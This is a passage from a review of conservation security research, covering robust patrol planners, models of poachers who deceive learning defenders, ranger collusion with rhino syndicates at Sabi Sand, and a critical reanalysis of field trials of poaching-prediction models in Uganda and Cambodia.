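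The comparison favours MIRROR in one respect, because the plans are judged by maximum regret, which MIRROR minimises, while three of its four rivals aim at something else. The researchers did not expect a worst-case planner to do much better on this measure than the middle-of-the-interval one. They calculated regret only over the poachers and patrol rules that the programs had found, so a poacher that no program found could cause more regret. None of the rivals was a plan drawn up by an experienced ranger, although MIRROR could include one on its starting list.

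The simulated deterrence looks far stronger than any estimated from patrol records. When the researchers fitted a similar formula to patrol data from Queen Elizabeth, they got deterrence terms between −0.04 and −0.31, compared with −5 in the simulator. These numbers are on different scales, though. In the simulator, −5 is the effect of going from no patrol effort to full effort, which divides the odds of poaching by about 150. A fitted term is the effect of one unit of normalised effort. The fitted term for two consecutive months was −0.165, which cuts the odds by 15% per unit.

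If one normalised unit were the whole range from no patrols to the heaviest, the simulator would overstate deterrence about thirtyfold. If a unit is a typical difference between cells, −5 would be right only in a park whose most heavily patrolled cells get about 30 such differences more than an unpatrolled cell, which seems like a lot even near a patrol post. So the simulated poachers are probably much more easily deterred than those in the records, and the fitted terms may not measure deterrence at all. MIRROR also did better at the other strengths of deterrence that the researchers tried. But the less poachers react, the less a park gains from planning around their reactions, and a simpler method might be enough.

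### Drawing possible attacks from a diffusion model

MIRROR's poacher follows a simple formula, and each cell has an independent chance of a snare. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* replaces the formula with a diffusion model, which learns to produce whole maps of poaching. During training, the software adds random noise to past maps in 1,000 small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo each step. Running the network on fresh noise gives a new, plausible map. The network also receives last month's patrol effort, so the maps can depend on where rangers went.

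A set of such maps shows patterns that a separate probability for each cell does not, such as snares turning up either in the north or in the south but rarely in both. On data from Murchison Falls, the diffusion model's mean squared error was 23.46, only 3% lower than a Gaussian process's (24.21) and 4% lower than linear regression's (24.40). In later tests by Kong and colleagues, a diffusion model was less accurate than logistic regression.

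Since the model may be wrong, the planner, DiffOracle, considers every distribution of attacks close to the learned one. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. Suppose the model predicts that snares are equally likely in the north and in the south. With a KL limit of 0.1, the true chance of snares in the south can be anything from 28% to 72%. If the model gives a pattern a 1% chance, the same limit lets the true chance rise to about 8%.

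DiffOracle then solves a game similar to MIRROR's, but nature chooses a distribution of attacks and the aim is to maximize the worst-case outcome instead of minimizing regret. The worst distribution for a given patrol plan weights the learned probability of each map by exp(−γ × wildlife left), so maps where the plan leaves less wildlife become more likely. For example, a plan might leave 8 units when the snares are in the north and 5 when they are in the south, with the model giving each a 50% chance. With γ = 0.3, nature's distribution puts 71% on the south.

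The network was trained on the original distribution, so DiffOracle needs a special method to draw maps from the altered one. It runs many candidate maps through the denoising steps and nudges them towards damaging patterns. At each step, it copies the better candidates and drops the others. The planner tests possible allocations of effort on the resulting maps, adds the best allocation to the rangers' list and repeats the process.

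The output is a mixed strategy over effort allocations. Each allocation only has to stay within the total budget, so a park would still need a route planner to turn it into patrols that rangers can walk.

The researchers tested DiffOracle on artificial data and on records from Murchison Falls, with patrol budgets of 1 and 5 units. Compared with planning directly from the diffusion model, it cut the average regret by 62% to 74% and the worst regret by 59% to 79%. The real data supplied only 31 test cases. Each was a cluster of 20 cells around one of the month's worst poaching spots, so the result gives little evidence about quieter parts of the park.

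The test also leaves out poachers' reactions. Regret here is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the poaching that rangers recorded that month, and that record is the same whichever plan the software proposes. The figures therefore measure how well DiffOracle performs when the forecast is wrong, not whether poachers would move in response to its patrols. Planning over several months is still future work.

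DiffOracle also has a convergence proof, with an extra allowance for using a limited sample of maps. The proof requires the number of samples to grow each round, but the experiments used 500 throughout. It also requires each added unit of patrol effort to help no more than the one before. This condition can fail because the wildlife formula never goes below zero, so in a cell that poachers would otherwise empty, the first unit of effort may save nothing while the next saves some animals.

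### Footprints and a poacher who fights back

In both of these planners, the poacher's behaviour comes from a formula or a trained model, whereas in an older line of work he learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) sets up a game in which a ranger and a poacher move around a grid at the same time. The poacher enters from a random point with a few snares. The ranger starts from her post, gains points by removing snares and catching him, and loses points whenever a snare catches an animal. Both leave footprints, and each sees only the other's prints in the cell they are standing in. Patrols can therefore change during the day, which none of the planners described so far allow.

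The DeDOL algorithm trains a neural network by deep Q-learning to estimate the value of each possible step, given the footprints seen so far. The ranger takes the step with the highest estimated value. DeDOL uses the same double oracle procedure as MIRROR. It trains a new ranger against the poacher's current mix of strategies and a new poacher against the ranger's mix, adds both to the lists of strategies, and repeats.

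The old strategies are important to keep on the lists because, if each network trained only against the other's latest strategy, the ranger might learn to go north, the poacher to go south, the ranger to follow him and the poacher to go back north. The 2026 study *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* reports this kind of cycling in a game where patrol drones must recharge. When attacker and defender learned separately by deep Q-learning, their play cycled and the defender gradually collapsed. Averaging over past strategies stabilised it.

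Wang and colleagues also found that a new strategy could fit its training opponent too closely, so they made the opponent play a randomly chosen strategy from its list 15% of the time. On a three-by-three grid, this raised the ranger's payoff against a perfect poacher from 0.60 to 0.73 on one map and from 0.12 to 0.64 on another. Using 10% instead lowered the payoff on the first map from 0.60 to 0.43, so part of the difference may be noise. DeDOL also trained first on each entry point separately and then on all of them together.

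On the small grid, where each game lasts four steps, a computer can work out the poacher's best possible response. DeDOL scored 0.85 and 0.86 on the two maps, while an exact game-solving method scored 1.01 and 1.05. A simple rule, in which the ranger follows the edge of the map until she sees footprints and then follows them, scored about zero. The exact method was impractical on larger grids. On a seven-by-seven grid with 75 steps per game, DeDOL scored −0.54 and −2.35, while the edge-following rule scored −4.06 and −4.25.

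The poacher in the larger games was another trained network, since nobody could calculate the perfect reply. If that network missed a good reply, DeDOL's patrol looks better than it is. Training took five days for a map of 49 cells, and Queen Elizabeth has about 2,500. Even so, this test is tougher in one way than those of MIRROR and DiffOracle, because the poacher trains to beat the finished patrol. A park could train a simulated poacher in the same way to look for weaknesses in any plan before sending rangers out. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) does this for teams of patrol robots, with a simulated attacker that learns under a time limit.

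### Better test games

Planners often test such algorithms on games with random payoffs because parks rarely publish their data. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) shows why these tests can mislead. If every payoff is a random number between 0 and 1 and the defender has 100 possible plans, always using the best single plan earns about 0.99 on average, so the defender has little need to randomise and the attacker's response hardly matters.

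GUARD builds games from public data instead. Its wildlife example uses the GPS tracks of six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, recorded between 2002 and 2007. It puts the 3,183 positions on a seven-by-seven grid, groups them into ten targets worth more where elephants were more common, and adds three ranger bases. When a patrol could cover several targets, the best plan mixed nine options, compared with one or two in random versions of the same game.

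The rangers didn't always do better in the random versions, though. In that wildlife game, they lost 0.207 with the real data and only 0.035 when all the payoffs were random. But they lost 0.253 when only the values of the targets were random, and 0.270 when the patrol schedules were random as well. The difference in how much the rangers needed to randomise was more consistent.

GUARD uses data on real animals, but its poachers are simulated, and they know the rangers' plan and choose the best target. In the wildlife game, a patrol also prevents 80% of the loss at a target. Krever and colleagues describe this figure as an observed rate of catching poachers, but they cite a study of habitat choice in a large mammal. Rangers in real parks rarely catch anyone. A planner who tested on GUARD would therefore see patrols that work much better than real ones, and randomising helps more when patrols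 work well.

Several 2026 studies use the same kind of elephant game to examine how a planner should respond when a poacher knows more than a simple model assumes, or has different goals. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* shows that when poachers know where the elephants are and rangers have only a forecast, a more accurate forecast can produce a worse patrol.

If the planner thinks the two valleys worth 10 and 6 are worth 20 and 12, the team still goes north five days in eight, which is the best split, because only the ratio matters. A planner who thinks they are worth 10 and 8 is much closer to the truth but lets the hunter take 4.44 instead of 3.75. In the simulated game in Etosha, the rangers scored −0.83 with a model trained only for accuracy, which had an average error of 0.11. They scored −0.17 with a model trained partly on the results of its patrols, although its error was four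 times as large. Training on patrol results requires a model of how the poacher will respond, so an error in that model affects the forecast as well as the patrol.

In *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, Sinha (2026) studies poachers who dislike risk. Suppose a hunter doesn't know which of two valleys the herd will be in this week, and his catch will be 10 if he chooses the right one and nothing if he doesn't. On average either valley is worth 5. Under one of Sinha's formulas, a moderate dislike of risk reduces its value to him to about 2.8, so he will put half his snares in each valley and take 5 for certain. In tests on the Lobéké elephants, more cautious attackers spread out over more targets and the best patrols shifted accordingly. Planning for the attacker's caution could improve the rangers' results, but they have to know how cautious he is.

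Rangers might learn what poachers value by varying their patrols and watching how poachers respond. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* tests this with the Lobéké data. After each simulated patrol, the program receives the target the poacher chose and updates its estimate of what he values. It can then choose the next patrol partly for the information it will provide. Real rangers find only some of the snares and can't tell where else poachers considered setting them, so learning in a park would take far longer.

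Other work makes no guess about what the attacker values and varies how much he can see. In *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026) assume that he may know the patrol schedule but not where the patroller is at any moment. They minimise the time until a patroller finds him, wherever he strikes. If travel takes no time, the patroller should spend more time where attackers are harder to find. For example, if she finds them half as fast in forest as in grassland, she should spend two thirds of her time in the forest. A planner who maximises snare finds would tend to do the opposite. When travel takes time, the problem is much harder, and they find good patrols only of certain simple shapes.

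*Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the patroller's strategy and sees every move. With three targets, each one step from a central point, a patroller who visits them in turn returns to each every six steps, so she stops any attack that takes at least six. If an attack on one target takes only four steps, the attacker can wait until she has just left it. To stop him, she has to return to that target after every visit to one of the others. A gang with a lookout near the ranger post might know almost as much as this attacker, but a farmer who checks his snares between jobs would not. A planner who prepares for the gang gives up some protection against the farmer.

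### Poachers outside the assumed set

All of these guarantees cover only the poachers the planner has allowed for. MIRROR's poachers remember one month of patrols, so its guarantee doesn't cover a hunter who remembers a whole season. DiffOracle can't cover any behaviour to which its learned model gives zero probability, however wide the planner makes the set, because the KL divergence is then infinite. A new road or a new buyer for meat could produce patterns that no past record contains.

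A larger set can make patrols worse. When DiffOracle let nature move too far from the learned distribution, its patrols performed worse because they prepared for very unlikely attacks. When it allowed almost no movement, it lost most of the benefit. DiffOracle used the setting that worked best on held-out records, but those records can't show how large the set must be to cover poachers' reactions to new patrols.

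Some evidence suggests that a rough guess at how people make mistakes is better than assuming they make none. In *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a study of decoys in computer networks, planning for an attacker who chooses by quantal response made the defence more robust to many kinds of error in the model. The researchers borrowed the attacker's rationality parameter from physical security and say it still has to be estimated from real attacks. A plan built around a very careless attacker can still backfire, as the one for λ = 0.1 did in the valleys.

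All the published tests of MIRROR, DiffOracle and DeDOL took place on computers. The PAWS researchers warn in *Generative AI for Social Impact* (2026) that patrol policies can quickly lose performance as poachers adapt and risks shift. A park that used one of these planners could at least watch, in the areas rangers still patrol, for signs that its set of possible poachers was wrong. If rangers keep finding snares in places that every poacher in the set would avoid, the set is incomplete.

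## When the opponent misleads the learner

The robust planners allow for many kinds of poacher, but each simulated poacher simply acts on his own preferences. A real poacher might try to mislead the system that learns from him by giving up some catch now to get a better one later.

### What rangers can learn from honest poachers

If attackers respond honestly, a defender can learn what they want by observing their responses to just three patrol mixes. In *Three Strategies to Success*, Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) assume that an attacker chooses by quantal response and that each target's appeal changes linearly with its patrol coverage. The logarithm of the ratio of attacks on two targets then equals the difference in their appeal.

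For the three valleys, this leaves five unknown numbers: a slope for each valley and a starting level for two of them, since only differences between starting levels matter. Each patrol mix gives two equations, one comparing the north with the west and one comparing the south with the west. Two mixes give four equations, one too few, and three give six. Three mixes are also enough for any larger number of targets, provided the mixes differ enough from one another.

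In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, the predicted attack probabilities were within about 0.02 of the true ones once the researchers had more than 2,000 attacks for each patrol mix. They consider this much data realistic because rangers in some areas find over a thousand snares a year. At that rate, collecting 6,000 attacks would take six years, and poachers' preferences would have to stay the same throughout. Park records show where rangers walked but not the mix behind their patrols, so the researchers suggest treating all patrols in a given period, such as one winter, as draws from a single mix.

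Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, allow a different attacker to arrive in every round, in the worst possible order. Each belongs to one of k types that the defender knows. Here regret is measured against the best single mix for the same attackers. Even if the defender sees only which target each attacker struck, the algorithm keeps regret over T rounds and n targets below a constant times

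T^(2/3) × n × k × (log nk)^(1/3)

so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The defender already knows how each type responds to any mix, so the algorithm only has to learn how often each type appears. It sets aside a few randomly chosen rounds for mixes to which the types respond differently, and uses the results to estimate how every other mix would have done.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With three valleys, two types of poacher, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a constant of 1 in the bound, it limits the average loss to 0.1 per round only after nearly 400,000 rounds. If rangers could tell which type had struck each time, a stronger bound would reach the same limit after about 3,200.

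Balcan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do well if the attackers could be of any type. In their proof, the defender has one guard and wants attackers to choose a harmless middle target. Each attacker does so only if the guard's coverage of the first target falls within a certain range. Each new range is one half of the previous one, picked by a coin toss, so the defender guesses right only half the time. In hindsight, a single level of coverage within the last and smallest range would have worked against every attacker.

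Both methods need attackers to respond truthfully. Haghtalab and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt, and Balcan and colleagues assume that each attacker chooses the target that is best for him in that round. If an attacker consistently imitated another type, the regret guarantee would still formally hold, but the algorithm would do well against the imitated type and the defender would have the wrong plan for the real attacker.

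### Pretending to want something else

In imitative deception, an attacker consistently behaves as if it had different payoffs. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019) proves that this gains the attacker nothing when the two sides want exactly opposite things. The three valleys were such a case, because the rangers lost whatever the hunter gained. Suppose instead that the rangers care most about the south, where the last leopards live.

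| Valley | Worth to the hunter | Worth to the rangers | Coverage if he is honest | Coverage if he pretends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 6 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| South | 6 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| West | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the hunter is honest, the rangers learn his real values and choose the mix from the earlier example. His expected payoff is then 3.75 in both the north and the south. By the usual tie-breaking rule he goes north, where the rangers' expected loss is 6 × 0.375, or 2.25.

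Suppose he acts, while the rangers are learning, as if the south were worth 10 to him and the north 6. The rangers move most of their patrols south. A hunter with those values would again find the two valleys equally good, so he can go north without revealing the deception. He now earns 10 × 0.625, or 6.25, and the rangers lose 3.75.

No other lie would get him more. The rangers can hold their loss to 3.75 whatever his preferences are, so they will never choose a plan with a larger loss. If he is going to strike the north, they therefore keep at least 0.375 of their coverage there, so he gets at most 6.25. By the same reasoning, he could get at most 2.25 in the south, and the west is worth only 2 to him.

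For security games in which teams can go to any target, *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proves that an attacker's best lie leads the defender to the maximin strategy, the plan with the best worst-case result. The defender can calculate that plan from her own values alone, so she has learned nothing from the records, but she still does no worse than the plan guarantees.

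The lie can still be very profitable for the attacker. In an example from *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, one guard divides her time equally among three targets when the attacker is honest, and he gains 1/3. By lying, he draws her away from one target completely and gains 1 there.

Gan and colleagues leave out what the attacker loses by lying while the defender is learning. In the valleys, suppose the rangers test the hunter by splitting their days equally. An honest hunter would go north and expect 6.67. The pretender has to go south and expects 4, so he loses 2.67 in each round of testing. Once the rangers adopt the wrong plan, he earns 2.5 more per round than he would have by being honest. He therefore gains overall if the rangers keep that plan for slightly more rounds than they spent testing him.

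*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) raised the problem of deception more generally, for games in which one side commits first and the other responds. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the responding player can always compute fake payoffs that are the best possible lie or close to it.

### Ways to make lying less profitable

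Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy, a rule for turning what she learns into a patrol plan, instead of always playing the plan that looks best. Suppose the rangers reduce coverage of the south by 0.01 whenever the hunter seems to value the valleys exactly as they do. A hunter who is pretending would then have to go south to keep up his act, and would earn only about 2.3, less than he would by being honest.

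The hunter can easily get around that rule alone by pretending to value the valleys almost as the rangers do, which still earns him about 6.2. If the rangers cut the south's coverage whatever they learn, an honest hunter will prefer the south, and the rangers will lose 6.35 instead of 2.25. They need a policy that works against all the lies together. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best such policy when the defender knows the possible attacker types. When she doesn't, they offer a rougher method, inspired by quantal response, in which she deliberately acts as if she were not perfectly rational. Both methods significantly improved the defender's results in randomly generated games.

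The defender can also allow for deception when she learns from attacks. In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, by Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), she starts with a probability for each type of attacker and updates it after every attack, knowing that he may be trying to mislead her. Suppose a poacher is equally likely to prefer the north or the south. If poachers always attack where they prefer, a single attack in the south proves that he prefers the south. If those who prefer the north attack the south half the time to mislead the rangers, the same attack raises the probability that he prefers the south only from 1/2 to 2/3. In computer experiments, allowing for deception greatly reduced both the defender's loss from it and the attacker's gain.

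It also takes a lot of computation, because the defender needs a plan for every possible sequence of attacks. Three targets and five rounds give 243 sequences, and ten targets and ten rounds give ten billion. Rangers would also need to know in advance the possible types and how likely each one is.

A simpler way to discourage lying is to learn slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that the attacker values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. The factor γ is below 1 because he is impatient or may have stopped attacking by then. With payoffs between 0 and 1, if an attack can't affect the defender's plan for D rounds, the most he can gain by misleading her is

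γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

The poacher will therefore never give up more than this in the current round. With γ = 0.9 and no delay, the limit is 10, which is too high to rule out any deception. A delay of 50 rounds cuts it to 0.05, so he will answer almost truthfully. If a round is a week, the rangers have to wait about a year before using each record. With γ = 0.99, reaching the same limit takes a delay of about 760 rounds, or more than 14 years.

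Delay works well against impatient attackers, but an organised group that expects to hunt in the same park for years has the most reason to lie and is the hardest to discourage. Delay also makes it harder to keep up with poachers who simply move.

Even with a delay, an attacker loses little by misleading the learner when two targets are almost equally good for the attacker, and the best patrol mix usually makes several targets equally good. Clinch, an algorithm for security games, is designed to tolerate wrong answers near such ties. It needs a number of tests roughly proportional to the number of targets, n, whereas earlier methods needed n³. For 20 areas, that is about 20 tests instead of 8,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rangers could get much of the benefit of delay by keeping one patrol mix for a whole season and then revising it using all the season's records.

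### Do poachers mislead rangers in this way?

The evidence for deliberate deception comes from proofs and computer experiments, and most snare hunters have little reason to try it. If 50 hunters use a park, one who moves his snares to mislead the planner takes the whole loss himself but changes only about 2% of the attacks.

Decoys would let poachers mislead a learner while giving up less than the models assume. In the models, every attack is real, so an attacker who deceives the learner gives up part of his catch. In a park, the record consists of snares that rangers found, so a hunter could leave old snares beside a patrol path in a poor valley and keep his working snares where they were. This could matter most where finds are rare. Srepok's dry-season data contain about 13 finds a year, so ten decoys in ten different squares would nearly double the evidence that a model learns from if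 rangers found them all. There is no evidence that hunters there have tried this.

Rhino poaching syndicates are closer to the model, because they operate for years and some have informants inside reserves. Kuiper, Olivier and colleagues (2025), in *Colluding rhino poachers exploit space–time variation in opportunity and risk*, studied Sabi Sand, a private reserve in South Africa's Greater Kruger region. Staff recorded 560 incidents between 2011 and 2021, including 104 rhino carcasses, 28 sightings of poachers, 16 armed encounters and 399 fence crossings. Some of the people who crossed may have been hunting for meat.

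The researchers compared the places where rhinos died with randomly chosen points in the reserve. Poaching was more likely near ranger camps and pumped water, and less likely near tourist lodges and main roads. Poachers also tended to enter the reserve near gates and ranger camps, the opposite of what one would expect if the camps deterred them. The model's AUC was 0.73, which left much of the pattern unexplained.

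Kuiper and colleagues attribute this to some rangers helping the poachers. Polygraph tests and follow-up investigations at Sabi Sand and several neighbouring reserves revealed many cases of rangers helping, mainly by telling poaching groups where rhinos and patrols were. Rangers spend most of their time near their camps, so they have the most current information about those areas.

The researchers considered two other explanations. Rangers might find more carcasses near their camps, but the team estimates that patrols find at least 95% of carcasses within a month. The reserve might have put the camps where poaching was already worst, but the camps stayed in place while the hotspots moved. Between August 2019 and October 2021, for example, poachers killed ten rhinos in one area of 58 square kilometres and seven in the other 520 square kilometres. In another area, they killed no rhinos for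 881 days but 45 during the rest of the study.

Reserve staff suggested that the hotspots move as poachers gain and lose helpers at particular camps. This is plausible, but the location data alone can't prove it, because there were only five camps and anything else they had in common could produce the same pattern. Staff who had been on duty near a killing failed polygraph tests more often than staff who took routine tests. But polygraphs are unreliable, and innocent people may be more nervous when questioned about a killing on their own shift.

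None of this shows that syndicates tried to mislead a model. An area where nobody kills a rhino for 881 days would look safe to a learning system, and a syndicate might leave such a gap to lure patrols away or because it had lost its informant. Sabi Sand's managers now use the study's results to decide where to patrol, so the syndicates have more reason to care what is in the records.

### When patrol plans leak

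An informant who passes on the day's patrol route defeats a random schedule even when the model's estimates are exactly right. In the original two-valley example, the hunter's gain is the rangers' loss and the team goes north five days in eight. A hunter who knows only the odds can expect to gain 3.75 a day. One who learns each morning where the team is going sets his snares in the other valley. He gains 6 on the five days when the team is in the north and 10 on the other three, an average of 7.5, which is twice what he could expect without the leak.

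If every day's plan leaks, the rangers do better to guard the north every day, which holds the hunter to 6. If only some plans leak, the five-in-eight mix remains best until more than 60% of them do, but the hunter's average rises steadily with the share leaked, from 3.75 with no leaks to 4.5 when one day's plan in five leaks.

Better learning can't fix this, but an informant would have less to sell if fewer people knew the route and it were chosen just before departure. Kuiper and colleagues recommend fair pay, financial training and debt counselling, so that rangers are harder to bribe. Sabi Sand began dehorning its rhinos on a large scale in 2022, which makes a leaked location worth less.

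Patrol records can help managers spot a leak. If a hunter doesn't know where the team is, the team should be in the north for about five in eight of his strikes there. If he almost always strikes there while the team is elsewhere, then probably someone is telling him the plan or he can see the team leave. Managers can check this only if they know when each attack took place. A snare may be weeks old when a ranger finds it, but Sabi Sand's staff find most rhino carcasses within hours.

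## Testing predictions in the field

Most of the models and planners described so far have been tested only on past records or simulated poachers. A few teams have sent rangers to places a model selected and counted what they found. The best documented of these trials are three in Queen Elizabeth, one in Murchison Falls and one in Srepok. The last of them ran until March 2019.

### Moving patrols in Queen Elizabeth

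Ecologists, not game theorists, ran the earliest of the five tests. In *Improving Law Enforcement Effectiveness and Efficiency in Protected Areas*, Critchlow, Plumptre and colleagues (2016) used patrol records to predict where illegal activity was most likely and shifted patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park towards those places. Detections rose "in some cases by over 250%" with no extra rangers.

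That figure is the best of several results. According to Gholami and Ford, nine patrol posts took part, the rangers concentrated on three areas, and detections rose significantly in two of them. The figure also counts cattle encroachment along with poaching, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's press release *WILDLIFE CRIMEFIGHTING BREAKTHROUGH* (2016). Rangers can hardly overlook a herd of cattle, but they miss most snares, so the gain for snares alone might be quite different.

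The trial measured detections, which rose, so it does not support the headline of the University of York's *Poaching patrol* (2016) that the new methods "decrease illegal activities". More detections for the same amount of walking mean that rangers looked in better places, but they don't show whether fewer people poached. If the new patrols had frightened poachers away, detections would eventually have fallen.

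The method also relies on an earlier finding, from 12 years of records, that poaching locations in the park vary little from year to year. But those records come from a period when rangers kept to their old patrols, and poachers who are rarely disturbed have little reason to move. They might have moved once rangers started to turn up at their usual spots.

### One month with INTERCEPT

Kar and colleagues tested INTERCEPT, their ensemble of decision trees, in the same park. They chose two areas of about nine square kilometres each where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had seldom gone. Rangers received GPS points, patrolled both areas on foot for a month, and decided for themselves exactly where to look.

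They found an elephant carcass without its tusks, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares and one active wire snare. Gholami, Ford and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, compare the month's observations with the average month from 2003 to 2015 in and around the same two areas:

| Type of crime | Trial month | Average month | Share of past months with fewer |
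|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching of elephant, buffalo or hippo | 1 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Other poaching, including snares | 3 | 0.73 | 91% |
| Fishing | 1 | 0.73 | 79% |
| Plant harvesting | 1 | 0.46 | 76% |
| Trespassing | 19 | 0.20 | 100% |

*AI for Social Impact* (2020), a summary of the PAWS research, presents the 91% as a success. But the researchers had picked these areas partly because rangers rarely went there, so rangers were bound to have found little in past months. A month of steady patrolling would probably have produced more finds than most of those months, whatever the model predicted. Even without a model, rangers had made three or more finds in the same category in about one past month in eleven.

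Trespassing, meaning signs such as litter and ashes, makes up 19 of the 25 observations. A good choice of place is unlikely to explain a jump in trespassing to almost a hundred times the usual rate. More likely, the rangers spent far more time there than before or recorded signs they would normally have ignored. Without trespassing, the month has six observations against an average of about two.

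Xu and colleagues later called this trial inconclusive because it had no control group. A useful control would have been to have rangers walk just as far in two equally neglected areas where the model predicted little poaching. The trial did show that rangers could find poaching in places they had overlooked, and it persuaded the park's managers to agree to a larger trial.

### Five months in 27 areas

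For the larger trial, Gholami and Ford used their hybrid of decision trees and a Markov random field. They drew every possible three-by-three-kilometre area in Queen Elizabeth that lay within five kilometres of a patrol post, and kept the 544 that rangers had patrolled neither very often nor very rarely. They classed an area as high-risk if the model predicted attacks in at least half of its nine cells, which was true of only 50. They then selected 5 high-risk and 22 low-risk non-overlapping areas, with at most two per post. Rangers didn't know which areas were high-risk.

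| Group | Areas | Kilometres walked | Snare finds | Finds per km | Areas with any find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 130 | 15 | 0.115 | 2 |
| Low | 22 | 322 | 4 | 0.012 | 3 |

The original paper gives the length of the field test as five months, while the later workshop paper and the 2020 summary give eight, with the same results. Five is more likely, because the researchers sorted the areas by the model's predictions for the five months from November 2016 to March 2017. They also describe the high-risk areas as having ten or twelve times as many finds per kilometre as the low-risk areas. The rounded rates of 0.12 and 0.01 suggest this, but the unrounded ratio is about nine.

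Most of the ninefold difference comes from a single area. The five high-risk areas had a mean of 3 finds and a standard deviation of 5.2, and only two of them had any finds, so the 15 finds must have been split 12 and 3. One area of nine square kilometres, possibly the territory of a single hunter, therefore accounted for 12 of the trial's 19 finds. Without it, the comparison is 3 finds in four high-risk areas against 4 finds in 22 low-risk ones.

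The result is weaker when areas are counted instead of finds. Two of five high-risk areas had snares, compared with three of 22 low-risk ones. If the model's labels had no predictive value, a split at least that favourable to the model would still occur by chance about 22% of the time.

Over the whole trial, rangers made 19 finds in 452 kilometres, or 0.042 per kilometre, compared with 0.04 for the whole park in the same months a year earlier. This doesn't count against the model, because rangers deliberately did most of their walking in places where it predicted few snares. They found more than usual only in the high-risk areas, where they walked 130 kilometres.

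### Three risk groups and no labels

Xu and colleagues designed the next two trials to answer some of these objections. They compared three risk groups instead of two, and chose only blocks of land that rangers had rarely patrolled, because a model could have scored well on often-patrolled blocks by repeating what the rangers already knew. They didn't tell the rangers which risk group each block was in, because rangers who expect snares search harder.

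In Murchison Falls the blocks were two kilometres on a side. The researchers sorted them by predicted risk under an ordinary amount of patrolling, using iWare-E, the ensemble that filters records by patrol effort. Rangers could not reach all the selected blocks, so the results cover only the cells they entered. The trial ran for two months, then for another three.

In Srepok, the team trained the Gaussian process version of iWare-E on dry-season records from January 2015 to April 2018 and averaged its predictions over blocks of three by three kilometres. They discarded the half of the blocks with the most past patrolling. From the rest, they chose high-risk blocks from the top fifth of predictions, medium-risk blocks from the middle fifth and low-risk blocks from the bottom fifth. The park manager then narrowed the choice to blocks near roads and inside the core zone, leaving five in each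 risk group. In December 2018, 72 rangers in teams of eight began patrolling with the GPS coordinates of the block centres.

The following table shows the results for Murchison Falls and for the first two months in Srepok. A find here means a one-kilometre cell where rangers saw any sign of poaching, however many snares it held.

| Trial and group | Cells entered | Cells with finds | Share | Km walked | Finds per km |
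|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017** | | | | | |
| High | 18 | 6 | 0.33 | 71.6 | 0.084 |
| Medium | 21 | 5 | 0.24 | 31.9 | 0.157 |
| Low | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 12.6 | 0.159 |
| **Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018** | | | | | |
| High | 36 | 17 | 0.47 | 197.4 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 34 | 7 | 0.21 | 83.4 | 0.084 |
| Low | 13 | 1 | 0.08 | 45.1 | 0.022 |
| **Murchison Falls, both periods** | | | | | |
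| High | 54 | 23 | 0.43 | 269.0 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 55 | 12 | 0.22 | 115.3 | 0.104 |
| Low | 23 | 3 | 0.13 | 57.7 | 0.052 |
| **Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019** | | | | | |
| High | 42 | 14 | 0.33 | 103.8 | 0.135 |
| Medium | 40 | 5 | 0.13 | 111.4 | 0.045 |
| Low | 36 | 0 | 0 | 84.1 | 0 |

In Srepok's second trial, in February and March 2019, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells.

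### Per cell or per kilometre

Xu and colleagues report the share of cells with finds, which follows the predicted order of the groups in every trial. For Murchison Falls, a chi-squared test, which checks whether such differences could easily arise by chance, gives a p-value of 0.0105. Almost all of this evidence comes from the second period. The same test on the first two months, November and December, gives a p-value of about 0.7, so those months alone don't distinguish the groups.

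In Murchison Falls, the results change when finds are divided by kilometres walked, because rangers walked about five kilometres in each high-risk cell but only two to two and a half in the others. The medium-risk group had the most finds per kilometre, and in the first period the high-risk group had the fewest. Over both periods, the differences in finds per kilometre are well within what chance would produce (a p-value of about 0.5).

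The researchers say they divided by cells because their model predicts whether poaching occurs in a cell, not how much rangers find for a given effort. This is only partly convincing, because they had sorted the blocks by the predicted chance of a find at a fixed amount of patrolling, so a fair test needs roughly the same patrolling in each group. They also map the model's predictions for several levels of effort.

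Dividing finds by kilometres walked is also misleading, because each cell counts only once however many snares rangers find there. Suppose a cell contains three lines of snares. A team that walks one kilometre and sees the first line scores one find per kilometre, while a team that walks five kilometres and removes all three lines scores 0.2. Dividing by distance therefore penalises the group where rangers walked furthest, whereas dividing by cells favours it.

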